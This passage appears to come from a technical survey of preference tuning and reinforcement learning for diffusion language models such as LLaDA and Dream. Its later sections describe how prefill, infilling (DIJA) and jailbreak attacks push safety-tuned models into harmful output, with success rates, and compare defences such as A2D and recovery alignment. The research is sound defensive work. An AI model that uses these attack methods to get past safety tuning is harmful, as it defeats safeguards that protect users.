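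The score variances in the table probably leave out the factor $\beta^2 = 0.04$. If they included it, the variance of the loss with eight draws should have been far higher than the measured 0.0026. If the factor is missing, the standard deviation of the score was about 0.2 with eight draws, 1.3 with one, and 9.3 with four unshared draws. For a learned pair with a true score of 2, the average weight would then be 0.12, 0.18 and 0.42 respectively. Learned and unlearned pairs would get almost the same weight only in the last case.

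Later projects have kept the ELBO, often with few draws. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes DPO with ELBOs on 1.5 million preference pairs for models of up to 100 billion parameters, and *DIFFA-2* (2026) applies VRPO with four shared draws to a model that answers questions about audio. For reinforcement learning, *GDSD* reports that about four draws are enough in practice. According to *LLaDA2.1* (2026), high variance and heavy computation kept earlier reinforcement learning on diffusion language models small in scale. Its method computes the ELBO contributions of all blocks of an answer in one run of the network per masking level.

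### Learning from unpaired labels

Preference pairs are expensive to collect, whereas many services already record whether a user liked a single answer. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, trained LLaDA on such labels. Their method, ELBO-KTO, adapts Kahneman-Tversky optimization, a loss named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses. For a single answer $y$, it starts from the estimated log-ratio $\hat r = \hat B_\theta(y) - \hat B_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ and computes

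$$\lambda\,\Big(1 - \sigma\big(\beta z\,(\hat r - b)\big)\Big)$$

where $z$ is +1 for a good answer and −1 for a bad one, $\lambda$ sets how much each kind counts, and $b$ is a baseline. In the original method, the baseline is the KL divergence between the tuned and the reference model. Estimating this for a diffusion model would take many extra network runs, so ELBO-KTO uses the average $\hat r$ of the current batch.

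If a good answer has $\hat r = 3$ and a bad one has $\hat r = -1$, the baseline is 1, so the good answer is 2 above it and the bad one is 2 below. In three settings, the baseline raised the tuned model's win rate against LLaDA by 5.3 to 9.3 percentage points.

It also has a drawback that Jindal and colleagues do not discuss. If both log-ratios fall by 10, to −7 and −11, the baseline falls to −9 and the loss is unchanged. The original baseline is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative, so the loss would reflect the drop in the good answer's probability. ELBO-KTO therefore reintroduces the weakness of DPO that allows likelihood displacement.

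ELBO-KTO's noise analysis closely follows VRPO's. The bias of the loss is at most $\lambda_{\max}\,\tfrac{\beta}{4}\,\mathbb{E}[\sqrt{\Psi}]$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the larger of the two values of $\lambda$ and $\Psi$ is the average variance of $\hat r - b$ in a batch. An extreme draw also distorts training less than in DPO, where a pair's weight approaches 1 when noise makes the pair look badly misranked. In ELBO-KTO, the weight is proportional to $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, with $u = \beta z(\hat r - b)$, and approaches zero as $u$ becomes large in either direction.

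A language model judged the tuned models' answers against those of the original LLaDA. ELBO-KTO won 65.9% of comparisons on the kto-mix-14k dataset and 62.3% on UltraFeedback, while LLaDA 1.5 won 57.2% and 60.3%. Jindal and colleagues caution that these win rates are not directly comparable, because ELBO-KTO was trained on examples from the same datasets and LLaDA 1.5 on different ones. The results show that unpaired labels can work for a diffusion model, but not that they work better than pairs.

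Removing good answers from the training data lowered the win rate much more than removing bad ones. Most of the gain in general helpfulness may therefore come from raising the ELBO of good answers. Safety tuning depends more on making bad answers less likely, so a high win rate is weak evidence of how well the method would suppress harmful output.

### Slower, weaker or shallower

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, noise reduced the model's gains after a fixed amount of training. The experiments do not settle whether noise slows learning or limits how much the model can learn, because all versions made only a single pass over the data, about 5,500 updates. An eight-draw version uses roughly eight times as much compute as a one-draw version. With the same compute, the one-draw version could have used larger batches or more updates, and it might have caught up, since noise in the update direction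 averages out.

None of the benchmarks measures depth. A model can gain four points on IFEval whether tuning changed its predictions throughout an answer or mainly at the start. The training data also contained too little about safety for a prefill test of LLaDA 1.5 to reveal much about VRPO, though other researchers have since used VRPO to train LLaDA on safety pairs.

In theory, noise could even make alignment deeper. Suppose the log-likelihood of a ten-token preferred answer has risen by 5 relative to the reference model, and that of the rejected answer has not changed. With $\beta = 0.2$, the exact score is 1 and the loss is 0.31, wherever in the answer the rise occurred. An estimate from one mask that hides half of the tokens counts the hidden tokens' contribution double.

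If tuning has raised every token's log-probability by 0.5, any such mask gives a score of 1 and a loss of 0.31. If the entire rise is on the first token, the score is 2 when the mask hides that token and 0 when it does not, so the average loss is 0.41. Training on the noisy estimate therefore favours the more even change, whereas training on the exact likelihood favours neither.

When the first token is visible, the pair looks unlearned, so the other tokens get an update with a weight of 0.5, whereas the exact score would give every token a weight of 0.27. Diffusion-DPO uses a separate loss for each noise level, which should have a similar effect.

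VRPO would largely remove this effect. Averaging eight draws before computing the loss shrinks the penalty for concentrating the change on one token from 0.10 to about 0.01. The most accurate estimate could therefore produce the shallowest alignment, at least among versions that learn the preferences equally well.

The example assumes that a token's log-ratio stays the same whichever other tokens are visible, which is unlikely in a real refusal. Once "I cannot" is visible, the model may already assign the rest such a high probability that even a large weight changes little. To test this, one could train two versions of LLaDA on safety pairs, one with one draw and the other with eight, stop when both refuse direct requests equally often, and compare how they respond to prefilled harmful answers.

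## Lowering the probability of rejected answers with only a lower bound

Averaging over more masks reduces estimation noise, but no number of masks closes the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood. This gap matters most when training tries to make an answer less probable. For example, a rejected answer might start with an ELBO of −12 and a true log-likelihood of −10. Training could then lower the ELBO to −15 while the log-likelihood rises to −9, widening the gap from 2 to 6. The ELBO would still be a valid lower bound and the loss would have improved, but the answer would be 2.7 times as probable as before.

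Raising the ELBO is safer than lowering it, because a large enough rise forces the likelihood up. If the log-likelihood starts at −10 and the ELBO rises from −12 to −8, the log-likelihood must rise to at least −8. If the ELBO rises only to −11, the log-likelihood could still fall to −10.5. No drop in the ELBO, however large, guarantees that the likelihood falls.

### How the gap widens

*DiPOD* (Jiang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) studies a model small enough that every likelihood can be computed exactly. The model generates two tokens, each A or B, and fills the two positions in random order. As with "She sells" earlier, the likelihood of "AA" is the average of its probabilities under the two orders, and the ELBO is the average of their logarithms.

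If every prediction has a probability of 0.5, both orders produce AA with probability 0.25, and the log-likelihood and the ELBO are both −1.39. If the two left-to-right predictions rise to 0.9 and the two right-to-left predictions fall to 0.1, the orders produce AA with probabilities 0.81 and 0.01. The true probability of AA rises to 0.41, but the ELBO falls to −2.41.

Penalizing AA alone would not take the model there, because each step lowers all four predictions. Something else has to raise the left-to-right predictions, such as updates for other answers that share the same weights. But once the orders are unequal, an ELBO penalty acts mostly on the wrong order. The gradient of a log-probability with respect to its logit is one minus the probability, here 0.1 for the likely order and 0.9 for the unlikely one. The penalty therefore pushes nine times as hard on the unlikely order, which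 hardly ever produces AA. The true log-likelihood weights each order by its share of the total probability, so its gradient pushes nine times as hard on the likely order.

When training raises the ELBO, the same imbalance is useful. It lifts the unlikely order most, which narrows the gap.

### An upper bound for penalized answers

In *SPG*, Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025) propose Sandwiched Policy Gradient as a direct remedy. As in GRPO, training compares several answers to each prompt. It raises the ELBO of answers with a positive advantage and lowers an upper bound on the log-likelihood of answers with a negative advantage. If both bounds hold, the resulting objective is a lower bound on the one computed from exact likelihoods, so it is sound to maximize.

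To derive the upper bound, write the likelihood as an average $\mathbb{E}[w]$ over masking paths, where $w$ is the model's probability of a path divided by the probability of drawing it. The ELBO is $\mathbb{E}[\log w]$. For any exponent $\alpha \ge 1$,

$$\log \mathbb{E}[w] \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\log \mathbb{E}[w^\alpha]$$

because the power gives large values extra weight. For "She sells", with an ELBO of −2.30 and a true log-likelihood of −2.08, the upper bound with $\alpha = 2$ is −1.93.

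For a long answer this is still intractable, since each $w$ is a product over a whole path. Wang and colleagues therefore derive a version with a separate term for each token:

$$U(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log \mathbb{E}_{t,\,y_t}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[i\ \mathrm{masked}]}{t}\; p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_t)^{\alpha}\right] + C$$

The constant $C$ does not depend on the model's weights, so training can ignore it. But without $C$, the expression is guaranteed to be an upper bound only if $\alpha$ is at least the number of tokens, and the experiments used values of $\alpha$ between 1 and 2 on answers of 256 tokens. For a ten-token answer masked over 100 equal steps, with $\alpha = 1.5$, $C$ is about 307. Log-probabilities cannot exceed zero, so a bound that high rules out almost nothing.

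The two-token example shows what remains when one drops the constant:

| Quantity for AA | All predictions at 0.5 | Unequal orders | Push on the likely order, relative to the unlikely one |
|---|---|---|---|
| True log-likelihood | −1.39 | −0.89 | 9 |
| ELBO | −1.39 | −2.41 | 1/9 |
| SPG's upper-bound term, $\alpha = 1.5$ | −1.39 | −1.09 | 3 |

SPG's term is below the true log-likelihood here, so it is not an upper bound. But it is much closer to the true value than the ELBO is, and its gradient mainly affects the order that matters. Wang and colleagues also point to this effect, noting that the power gives more weight to tokens the model predicts confidently.

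An estimate of the upper-bound term from a few masks is also too low on average, because the logarithm is taken after averaging. With a single mask, the power and the logarithm cancel and leave the ordinary log-probability, which the ELBO also uses, with a different weighting. For penalized answers, the method therefore uses an equal mixture of the upper-bound term and the ELBO, which is more stable.

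### SPG against ELBO-only training

Wang and colleagues trained LLaDA with reinforcement learning on school and competition mathematics (GSM8K and MATH500), Sudoku, and Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic. All versions below raised the ELBO of good answers and differed only in how they treated bad ones. The scores are percentages, averaged over three answer lengths.

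| Treatment of bad answers | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 77.4 | 32.7 | 45.5 | 68.8 |
| Lower the ELBO | 80.9 | 37.4 | 67.1 | 82.4 |
| Lower the upper-bound term | 81.6 | 36.7 | 69.3 | 86.1 |
| Lower the mixture | 83.1 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |

Lowering the ELBO of a bad answer doesn't guarantee that its likelihood falls, yet doing so achieved 60% to 90% of the mixture's gain over ignoring bad answers. This suggests that the likelihood does often fall. The clearest sign of a limit came on Sudoku, where ELBO-only training improved quickly but levelled off early, while the upper-bound version learned more slowly but reached a higher reward.

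The choice of masks could matter more than the choice of bound. LLaDA generates text in blocks of 32 tokens, so the researchers masked answers in the same pattern, with earlier blocks visible and later ones hidden. On Countdown, the upper-bound version scored 69.3% with these masks and 45.4% with random ones. The researchers also reported each method's best checkpoint by test accuracy, which can hide a later collapse.

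SPG has had mixed results elsewhere. In *DARE*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reran several training methods in a shared codebase. SPG raised LLaDA's score on GSM8K from 76.5% to 83.5%. But it lowered the scores of Dream, another diffusion language model, from 77.2% to 59.4% on GSM8K and from 57.9% to 17.7% on the programming test HumanEval. Yang and colleagues attribute such failures mainly to noisy estimates.

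### Does the bound stay tight?

Jiang and colleagues tracked the gap while they trained the two-token model. It grew substantially when they used the ELBO for both good and bad answers. It grew less with SPG, but still substantially. They call this double drift because once the ELBO drifts away from the log-likelihood, its gradient also drifts away from the one that would improve the reward.

The DiPOD method adds a small multiple $c$ of the ELBO's gradient for every answer the model samples, whether good or bad. The gradient of the true log-likelihood averages to zero over a model's own samples, so this addition would have no average effect if the ELBO were exact. When the ELBO is inexact, only the gradient of the gap between it and the true log-likelihood remains on average, and the addition shrinks that gap. In ELBO-only training, this is the same as adding $c$ to every advantage. With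 $c = 0.05$, an answer with an advantage of −1 still gets a penalty of 0.95.

In the two-token model, the addition limited the gap. On LLaDA, with answers of 256 tokens, it raised the Countdown score from 12.5% to 75.4% for ELBO-only training and from 52.0% to 80.1% for SPG. SPG's Sudoku score rose from 25.1% to 97.6%. At 128 and 512 tokens, however, the addition lowered SPG's scores on both puzzles. For example, its Countdown score at 128 tokens fell from 68.8% to 44.5%.

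The large gains are also fragile. SPG's Countdown score was 55.5% with $c = 0.03$, 80.1% with 0.05 and 52.7% with 0.07. Jiang and colleagues note that results can also differ a lot between random seeds. Wang and colleagues had reported 70.7% for SPG at this length, which would shrink the gain from 28 points to about 9. The two-token experiment shows that the gap can grow during tuning, but we can't tell from benchmark scores how much it grew in LLaDA.

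### Training collapse and self-distillation

*GDSD* (2026) argues that errors in the ELBO can make training collapse. ELBO-based methods usually reuse a batch of answers for several updates and compute GRPO's probability ratio from two ELBOs. In the opening example, the true ratio is 2.7, but the ratio computed from the ELBOs is 0.05. Under the usual clipping rule, a penalized answer with a ratio this low gets no further update from the batch, so training would stop penalizing an answer that had become more probable.

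A second mismatch is that the ELBO describes random-order generation, which LLaDA does not normally use, so even a perfectly tight ELBO would give the wrong probability for the ratio.

*GDSD* bases its claim about collapse partly on *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which attributes the collapse to noise instead of the bound gap. When Zhong, Wang and colleagues trained all of LLaDA's weights with GRPO, the reward collapsed after about 300 steps. The ratio is an exponential, so an error of +5 in the log-ratio multiplies it by 148. The clipping rule puts no upper limit on the ratio of a penalized answer, so a single bad estimate can cause a very large update. That update moves the model further from the one that wrote the answers, which makes later ratios noisier.

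Their solution limits every ratio and divides each update by the sum of the ratios. Training then remained stable for over 1,000 steps while still using bound-based estimates, so a gap between the bound and the true likelihood doesn't make collapse inevitable. Noisy ratios cannot be the whole explanation either, because the reward also collapsed in a run with the ratio fixed at 1 and in SPG, which uses no ratio. Zhong and colleagues attribute SPG's failure to reusing old answers without correction. A widening gap could also explain it, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

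*GDSD* avoids both the ratio and the ELBO. It works out how the optimal model's predictions would differ from the current model's, and trains the network to match them. Leaving aside a similar term that keeps the model near the reference, the loss for a masked answer is

$$\Big(\log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x, y_t)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x, y_t)} - \psi A(y)\Big)^2$$

Here $p(y \mid x, y_t)$ is the product of the predicted probabilities for the masked tokens, $A(y)$ is the advantage, and $\psi$ sets how strongly rewards change the model. With an advantage of −0.5 and $\psi = 2$, the log-probability of the masked tokens should fall by 1. If it has already fallen by 1.4, the loss pushes it back up.

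This should limit the problem in the two-token example. Every mask has its own target, so the model cannot satisfy the loss just by making the unlikely order ever less likely. It must also lower the probability it gives the second token when only that token is hidden, and the likely order depends on that probability.

On Dream, the method averaged 81.3% on Sudoku and 67.5% on Countdown, compared with 71.8% and 66.8% for the best ELBO-based method. A variant that also subtracts the average log-probability over the vocabulary reached 91.4% on Sudoku and 83.5% on Countdown. Most of the improvement on Countdown therefore came from this extra step, not from removing the ELBO. The best ELBO-based method, from *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, uses one ratio for the whole answer. In that paper's tests, it trained stably, while a version that split the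 ELBO into token ratios collapsed.

### When the bias is negligible

Zhu and colleagues, who tuned LLaDA 1.5, consider the ELBO's bias negligible for a well-trained model when the masking process has infinitely many steps. Using that many steps removes the error from coarse masking, and the ELBO is then exact if the model's predictions also agree across orders, which depends on how well it is trained. In that case the gradient is exact too, because the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood is never negative and so has zero slope wherever it equals zero. Jiang and colleagues accept this argument for the start of tuning but object that tuning can move the model away from that point.

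Zhu and colleagues' claim is therefore most plausible for tuning that stays close to a well-trained starting model. LLaDA 1.5 probably stayed close, since its estimates remained almost perfectly correlated with those of the reference model. DPO also gives a pair less weight as its score grows. Reinforcement learning that keeps penalizing new answers, often without a KL penalty, has more opportunity to widen the gap. Even so, Choi and colleagues penalized poor outputs through an ELBO in their image experiments, and their models trained well.

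Safety pairs may be harder even at the start. A model well trained on ordinary text can still make inconsistent predictions about harmful instructions, which were probably rarer in its training data.

Zhu and colleagues also argue that the symmetry of the DPO loss reduces the remaining error, which is true if the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood changes equally for both answers. But raising an ELBO tends to narrow the gap and lowering one can widen it, in which case the errors add up. Suppose the rejected answer from the opening example is paired with a preferred one whose ELBO rises from −11 to −10 and whose log-likelihood rises from −9.5 to −9. Measured by ELBOs, the model has moved 4 towards the preferred answer, but measured by log-likelihoods, it has moved 0.5 towards the rejected one.

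### Mismatched probabilities in autoregressive models

Autoregressive models can have a related problem because developers usually generate answers with one program and compute gradients with another. As *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the two programs round numbers and order additions differently, so they assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. The difference is small on average, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that it can reach 1.0 for extreme tokens.

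A few such tokens can ruin training. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes collapses triggered by a single token with a probability above 0.4 in the sampling software and about 0.01 in the training software. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, the reward crashed when the ratio used only the sampling software's probabilities. Putting the training software's probability in the numerator kept the two programs' probabilities close and the reward rising.

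Collapse alone therefore doesn't prove that there is a bound gap. The autoregressive mismatch is also easier to correct, because both programs compute a probability for every token. Developers can reweight a token by the ratio of the two, here 0.01 / 0.4 = 0.025, or discard it. *FP8-RL* (2026) lists further remedies, including a more precise number format. An ELBO has no second figure to compare it with, so developers can't tell how far off it is. Rounding errors also have no inherent tendency to grow when training lowers an answer's probability.

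### Penalized answers that remain reachable

The experiments on SPG, DiPOD and GDSD measured rewards and accuracy, mostly on reasoning tasks. None tested whether a model can still be made to write a harmful answer that training penalized. Accuracy is a poor substitute for that test, because a model that normally solves a Sudoku correctly can score well even if a wrong solution keeps much of its probability. But a harmful answer that the model rarely writes unprompted can still be dangerous if an attacker can steer generation towards it.

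A more direct check would use the exact method of Turok and colleagues to replay each penalized answer under the model's usual rule for choosing positions and compare its log-likelihood before and after tuning. If the ELBOs had fallen much further than the log-likelihoods, tuning would have lowered the answers' probabilities less than the loss indicated. Repeating the comparison under other rules would show whether an answer had become improbable in the usual order but stayed probable in another.

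## LLaDA and Dream: testing how deep safety tuning goes

The experiments on SPG, DiPOD and GDSD left open whether an attacker can still get a model to give a harmful answer after ELBO-based training has penalized that answer. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this in *A2D*. They measured how deep the existing alignment of LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5 goes, then tuned those two models and Dream for safety in four ways, including DPO with ELBOs. They then checked whether the models still produced harmful text when part of a harmful answer was already in place.

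### KL divergence by generation step

For Llama 2 and Gemma, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base models at each token from left to right. A masked diffusion model can fill in positions in any order, so Jeung and colleagues followed the steps of generation instead. They took 150 harmful requests from BeaverTails and had LLaDA's base model answer them. They then blanked out each answer and restored it one token at a time. Before restoring a token, they compared the two models' predictions for it:

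$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\mathrm{aligned}}(h_i \mid x, h_S)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{base}}(h_i \mid x, h_S)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the harmful answer, $S$ is the set of positions already restored, and $i$ is the next position. They restored the positions in three orders: from left to right, by the model's confidence, and at random.

In every order, the divergence for both LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5 was high in the earliest steps and then fell quickly. By this measure, both models' alignment is shallow in terms of generation steps, but not necessarily in terms of token position. Under the random order, the first tokens generated can be anywhere in the answer, so the aligned models must also differ from the base model at late positions while most of the answer is still blank. Part of that difference may be trivial, because refusals are short and an aligned model probably predicts only end markers after them.

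LLaDA had no preference tuning, so DPO with ELBOs cannot have caused its early drop. Training only on example answers raises the ELBO of good answers but does not require lowering the ELBO of bad ones.

*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar concentration by looking for the words "sorry" and "can't" among the predictions of LLaDA and Dream. These words were most often the top prediction within the first 8% of generation steps and near the start of the answer. The researchers also placed a short phrase agreeing to help into an otherwise blank answer before generation began. The phrase raised LLaDA's rate of harmful output from 1.3% to 93.9% and Dream's from 1.9% to 74.1% when it was at the very start of the answer. When it was three quarters of the way through, it still raised LLaDA's rate to 29.7%, but Dream's only to 5.1%. Placing a refusal at the start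 reduced the rate for the base version of LLaDA from 86.3% to 7.7%, much as it had for the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma.

Tokens from a harmful answer can get LLaDA to comply even when they don't form a phrase. In *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models*, Yamabe and Sakuma (2025) interrupted LLaDA while it was writing 128-token answers and replaced its draft with a harmful answer, leaving only a few randomly placed tokens visible. A single visible token raised the attack success rate from 2.0% to 17.3%, and about eight tokens, or 6% of the answer, raised it to 68.7%.

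### Four ways to tune for safety

Jeung and colleagues had no access to the original alignment data, so all four of their methods started from the finished chat models. Each method trained only small matrices added to the model.

Refusal training used harmful requests from BeaverTails, each with a refusal as the answer. Supervised tuning used only the safe answers in that dataset and encouraged the model to be helpful. Neither method used harmful answers. The third method was VRPO, the version of DPO that produced LLaDA 1.5. Here it used pairs of a safe and a harmful answer to the same request.

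The fourth, their own, is A2D (any-order, any-step defence). It takes a harmful answer, masks each token with probability $t$, and trains the model to put the end marker, which normally closes a text, in every blank:

$$-\sum_{i\ \mathrm{masked}} \log p_\theta(\mathrm{end} \text{ at } i \mid x, h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the partly masked harmful answer. Since $t$ varies between 0 and 1, the model learns to stop whether a few harmful words are visible or nearly the whole answer is. Training also includes safe answers, for which the model must restore the original tokens, so that it does not learn to end every text.

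A2D resembles the recovery training of Llama 2, but it uses end markers instead of refusals. End markers fit into a gap of any size, while a refusal needs several blanks in a row. LLaDA and Dream had also seen this marker often in training, since their developers used it to pad short texts.

Two tests then put harmful text into the answer. The first is the prefill test, and the second is an infilling test based on an attack called DIJA, which fixes harmful text on both sides of the blanks. The table also includes ready-made jailbreak prompts, which leave the entire answer to the model. It shows the percentage of 160 requests from HarmBench, a common safety benchmark, that ended in harmful output.

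| Model | Test | Before | Refusal training | Supervised tuning | VRPO on safety pairs | A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | Jailbreak prompts | 14.6 | 5.0 | 44.0 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| | Prefill | 69.6 | 65.8 | 56.9 | 9.0 | 1.9 |
| | Infilling | 82.9 | 79.6 | 78.8 | 45.0 | 1.3 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | Jailbreak prompts | 12.7 | 7.1 | 45.6 | 11.0 | 5.0 |
| | Prefill | 67.7 | 66.0 | 60.4 | 57.3 | 3.8 |
| | Infilling | 82.7 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 72.5 | 3.5 |
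| Dream | Jailbreak prompts | 0.2 | 0.0 | 31.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Prefill | 64.0 | 34.4 | 63.1 | 12.7 | 0.0 |
| | Infilling | 84.4 | 85.4 | 89.4 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

Refusal training on LLaDA produced clearly shallow alignment. It cut the jailbreak success rate by two thirds but barely changed the other two rates. Supervised tuning made the models much more vulnerable to jailbreak prompts, similar to how fine-tuning on harmless data had weakened Llama 2's safety. The slightly lower prefill rate after supervised tuning on LLaDA is therefore hard to interpret as deeper alignment.

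VRPO did far better on LLaDA, at least in the prefill test. With harmful text on both sides of the blanks, the infilling attack still succeeded almost half the time. A2D brought the success rates of both attacks close to zero, and the KL divergence between LLaDA 1.5 and the base model then stayed high throughout generation. The infilling attack's success rate also stayed low when Jeung and colleagues changed the order in which the models filled the blanks. Across five orders and all three models, it was between 77% and 88% before A2D and at most 3.8% afterwards.

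An even harder test left a single sentence blank in an otherwise complete harmful answer. A2D kept the attack's success rate near zero on all three models, while every other method left it above 60% on Dream.

### General preferences and safety pairs

The table allows a second comparison, because LLaDA 1.5 is LLaDA tuned with VRPO on general preference pairs instead of safety pairs. That tuning changed the prefill rate from 69.6% to 67.7% and the infilling rate from 82.9% to 82.7%, which is no more than the variation between repeated runs. VRPO on safety pairs lowered the same rates by 61 and 38 percentage points. Both versions started from the same weights and replaced log-likelihoods with ELBOs, so using ELBOs did not stop preference tuning from changing how LLaDA continues an answer that has already turned harmful.

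The LLaDA result also holds on two other sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. Prefill attacks on the VRPO version succeeded 1.3% of the time on AdvBench and 7.5% on JailbreakBench, and infilling attacks succeeded 11.3% and 22.5% of the time. After refusal training, all four rates were above 60%.

It does not hold up on other models. Prefill success on LLaDA 1.5 fell by only about ten points, to 57.3%, and infilling success fell to 72.5%. But VRPO also did little to protect this model against jailbreak prompts, so the tuning seems to have been weak overall rather than specifically shallow. The reason is unclear, since LLaDA 1.5 has the same architecture as LLaDA and very similar weights. The averages cover three random seeds, but if the seeds varied only the evaluation, a single poor training run could explain the result.

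Dream looks more like a model with shallow alignment. After VRPO, it resisted every jailbreak prompt and most prefill attacks, but infilling attacks succeeded 68.1% of the time.

Yamabe and Sakuma also tuned LLaDA with DPO, with much less encouraging results. On JailbreakBench, the same infilling attack's success rate fell only from 92.0% to 88.0% for LLaDA and from 89.7% to 87.0% for LLaDA 1.5. Jeung and colleagues had lowered it to 22.5% for LLaDA on that benchmark. A difference in how strictly the papers judged success probably doesn't explain the gap, since they report similar rates for the untuned model (92.0% and 87.5%). Most of the gap probably comes from differences in tuning, such as the choice of preference pairs, the learning rate or the length of training.

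### Training from partly harmful answers

Yamabe and Sakuma offer an explanation for such failures. Safety training usually lowers the chance that the model will write a harmful answer from a blank start, but this doesn't necessarily lower the chance that it will complete one someone else has begun. Suppose a model writes a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts from a blank start, but nine times out of ten when half of it is already visible. Training could make the first rate ten times lower and leave the second unchanged.

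They tested this with reinforcement learning. In their method, recovery alignment, training starts from an answer in which some harmful tokens are already visible. The model completes the answer, and a reward model scores the result. The number of visible tokens grows over the course of training. A control version used the same algorithm, reward model and harmful requests but always started from a blank answer. The table shows attack success rates for LLaDA, with harmful tokens at random positions in the first five columns:

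| Training | 1 visible token | 4 tokens | 8 tokens | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 88.7 | 96.7 | 92.0 |
| DPO | 10.0 | 26.0 | 51.7 | 81.7 | 95.3 | 88.0 |
| Reinforcement learning from a blank answer | 7.3 | 22.0 | 49.0 | 76.7 | 92.3 | 82.3 |
| Recovery alignment | 0.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 50.7 | 35.7 |

The last two rows are the cleanest evidence on depth in a diffusion language model, because they differ only in where the training answers start. Changing that starting point lowered the success rate with 16 visible tokens from 76.7% to 8.3%. This matches the effect of recovery training on Llama 2 and agrees with Young's conclusion that someone has to supply the harmful openings.

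When recovery alignment training started from too many harmful tokens, the model learned to get reward with meaningless answers. The attack still worked half the time when 32 tokens, a quarter of the answer, were in place.

### Why safety pairs went deeper

The two uses of VRPO differ most obviously in their data. The main categories that Zhu and colleagues list for LLaDA 1.5 leave only about 2% of the pairs, or 7,000, for safety and everything else. Even so, 7,000 safety pairs would not be a small number, since Zhao and colleagues considerably lowered the success of prefill attacks on Llama-3 with only about 400 harmful requests. But the actual number of safety pairs may be much lower, and they had little influence on each update because they were mixed with so many other pairs.

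The safety version also used a learning rate a hundred times higher than the 0.0000005 used for LLaDA 1.5. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the safety version trained only added matrices, which usually need a higher rate. Still, some of the difference in results between general and safety pairs could come from how much each run changed the model.

Another possible cause is that VRPO trains on harmful answers as well as safe ones. The two methods that use harmful answers, VRPO and A2D, lowered LLaDA's prefill rate below 10%, while the two that don't left it above 55%. But refusal training nearly halved Dream's prefill rate without using any harmful answers, and VRPO had little effect on LLaDA 1.5 despite using many.

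Random masking may also have contributed, though neither study tested this. VRPO estimates the ELBO of a rejected answer from randomly masked copies. In a ten-token answer, every number of visible tokens from zero to ten is equally likely. Training therefore often gives the model a harmful answer with some words missing and makes the original words less probable in those gaps. This is close to what happens in an infilling attack. Yamabe and Sakuma describe ordinary safety training as always starting from a blank answer, but that description fits reinforcement learning better than it fits DPO with ELBOs.

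If this is right, some of the depth comes from the procedure that makes the likelihood inexact. An exact method, such as Turok and colleagues', would replay a rejected answer in a single order and show the model only the gaps that occur in that order.

There are reasons not to give this too much weight. DPO on an autoregressive model also trains on partly harmful contexts, because the model predicts each token of the rejected answer from the harmful tokens before it. Random masking adds only the contexts where harmful text follows the gap. Those contexts should help most in the infilling test, but VRPO improved the prefill rate more. Random masks also did not help LLaDA in refusal training, where the visible text was always part of a refusal. Yamabe and Sakuma's DPO presumably used random masks too, but it hardly helped against infilling.

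One could separate these effects by running VRPO twice on the same safety pairs, once with random masks and once with masks that always hide the end of the answer. The second version would train on the same kinds of context as an autoregressive model. If random masking matters, the two versions should do about equally well in the prefill test but differ in the infilling test.

### What to write instead

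VRPO's weakness against infilling may have a simpler cause. DPO makes the original harmful words less probable in a gap but does not determine what replaces them. The safe answer does not help, because the model is trained to predict its words only when the visible text around them is also safe.

Suppose a model filling a gap in a harmful answer assigns a probability of 0.6 to the original word, 0.3 to an equally harmful synonym and 0.1 to everything else. If training lowers the original word to 0.1 and the other probabilities rise in proportion, the synonym reaches 0.675, and the chance of a harmful word falls only from 0.9 to 0.775. This is a small example of likelihood displacement, and it would occur with exact likelihoods too.

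In the prefill test, the model has room to write a full refusal after the harmful opening. In the infilling test, it would have to fit the refusal between two pieces of harmful text, where almost any refusal reads as out of place. A2D avoids this problem by training the model to replace harmful text with an end marker. Jeung and colleagues also tried three other tokens in place of the end marker, including the word "the" and a symbol the model had never seen. Infilling attacks on these versions succeeded at most 3.1% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the end marker. Training on a definite target seems to matter much more for safety than the choice of token, although the other tokens lowered scores on a general knowledge test by about three to eight points.

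This could also explain why DPO helped much more in one of Yamabe and Sakuma's tests than in another. When an attack fixed only two short labels and left the rest of the answer blank, DPO cut its success rate from 67.3% to 35.3%. DPO had almost no effect when a quarter of the answer was already filled in.

### The missing autoregressive control

Jeung and colleagues did not run DPO on an autoregressive model with the same pairs, so their results cannot show whether exact likelihoods would have led to deeper or shallower alignment. The nearest comparison is with the DPO experiments on Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Yi, where prefill success after tuning ranged from 6.0% for Gemma-2-2B to 60.0% for Qwen3-8B. The three diffusion models fall within that range, at 9.0%, 12.7% and 57.3%.

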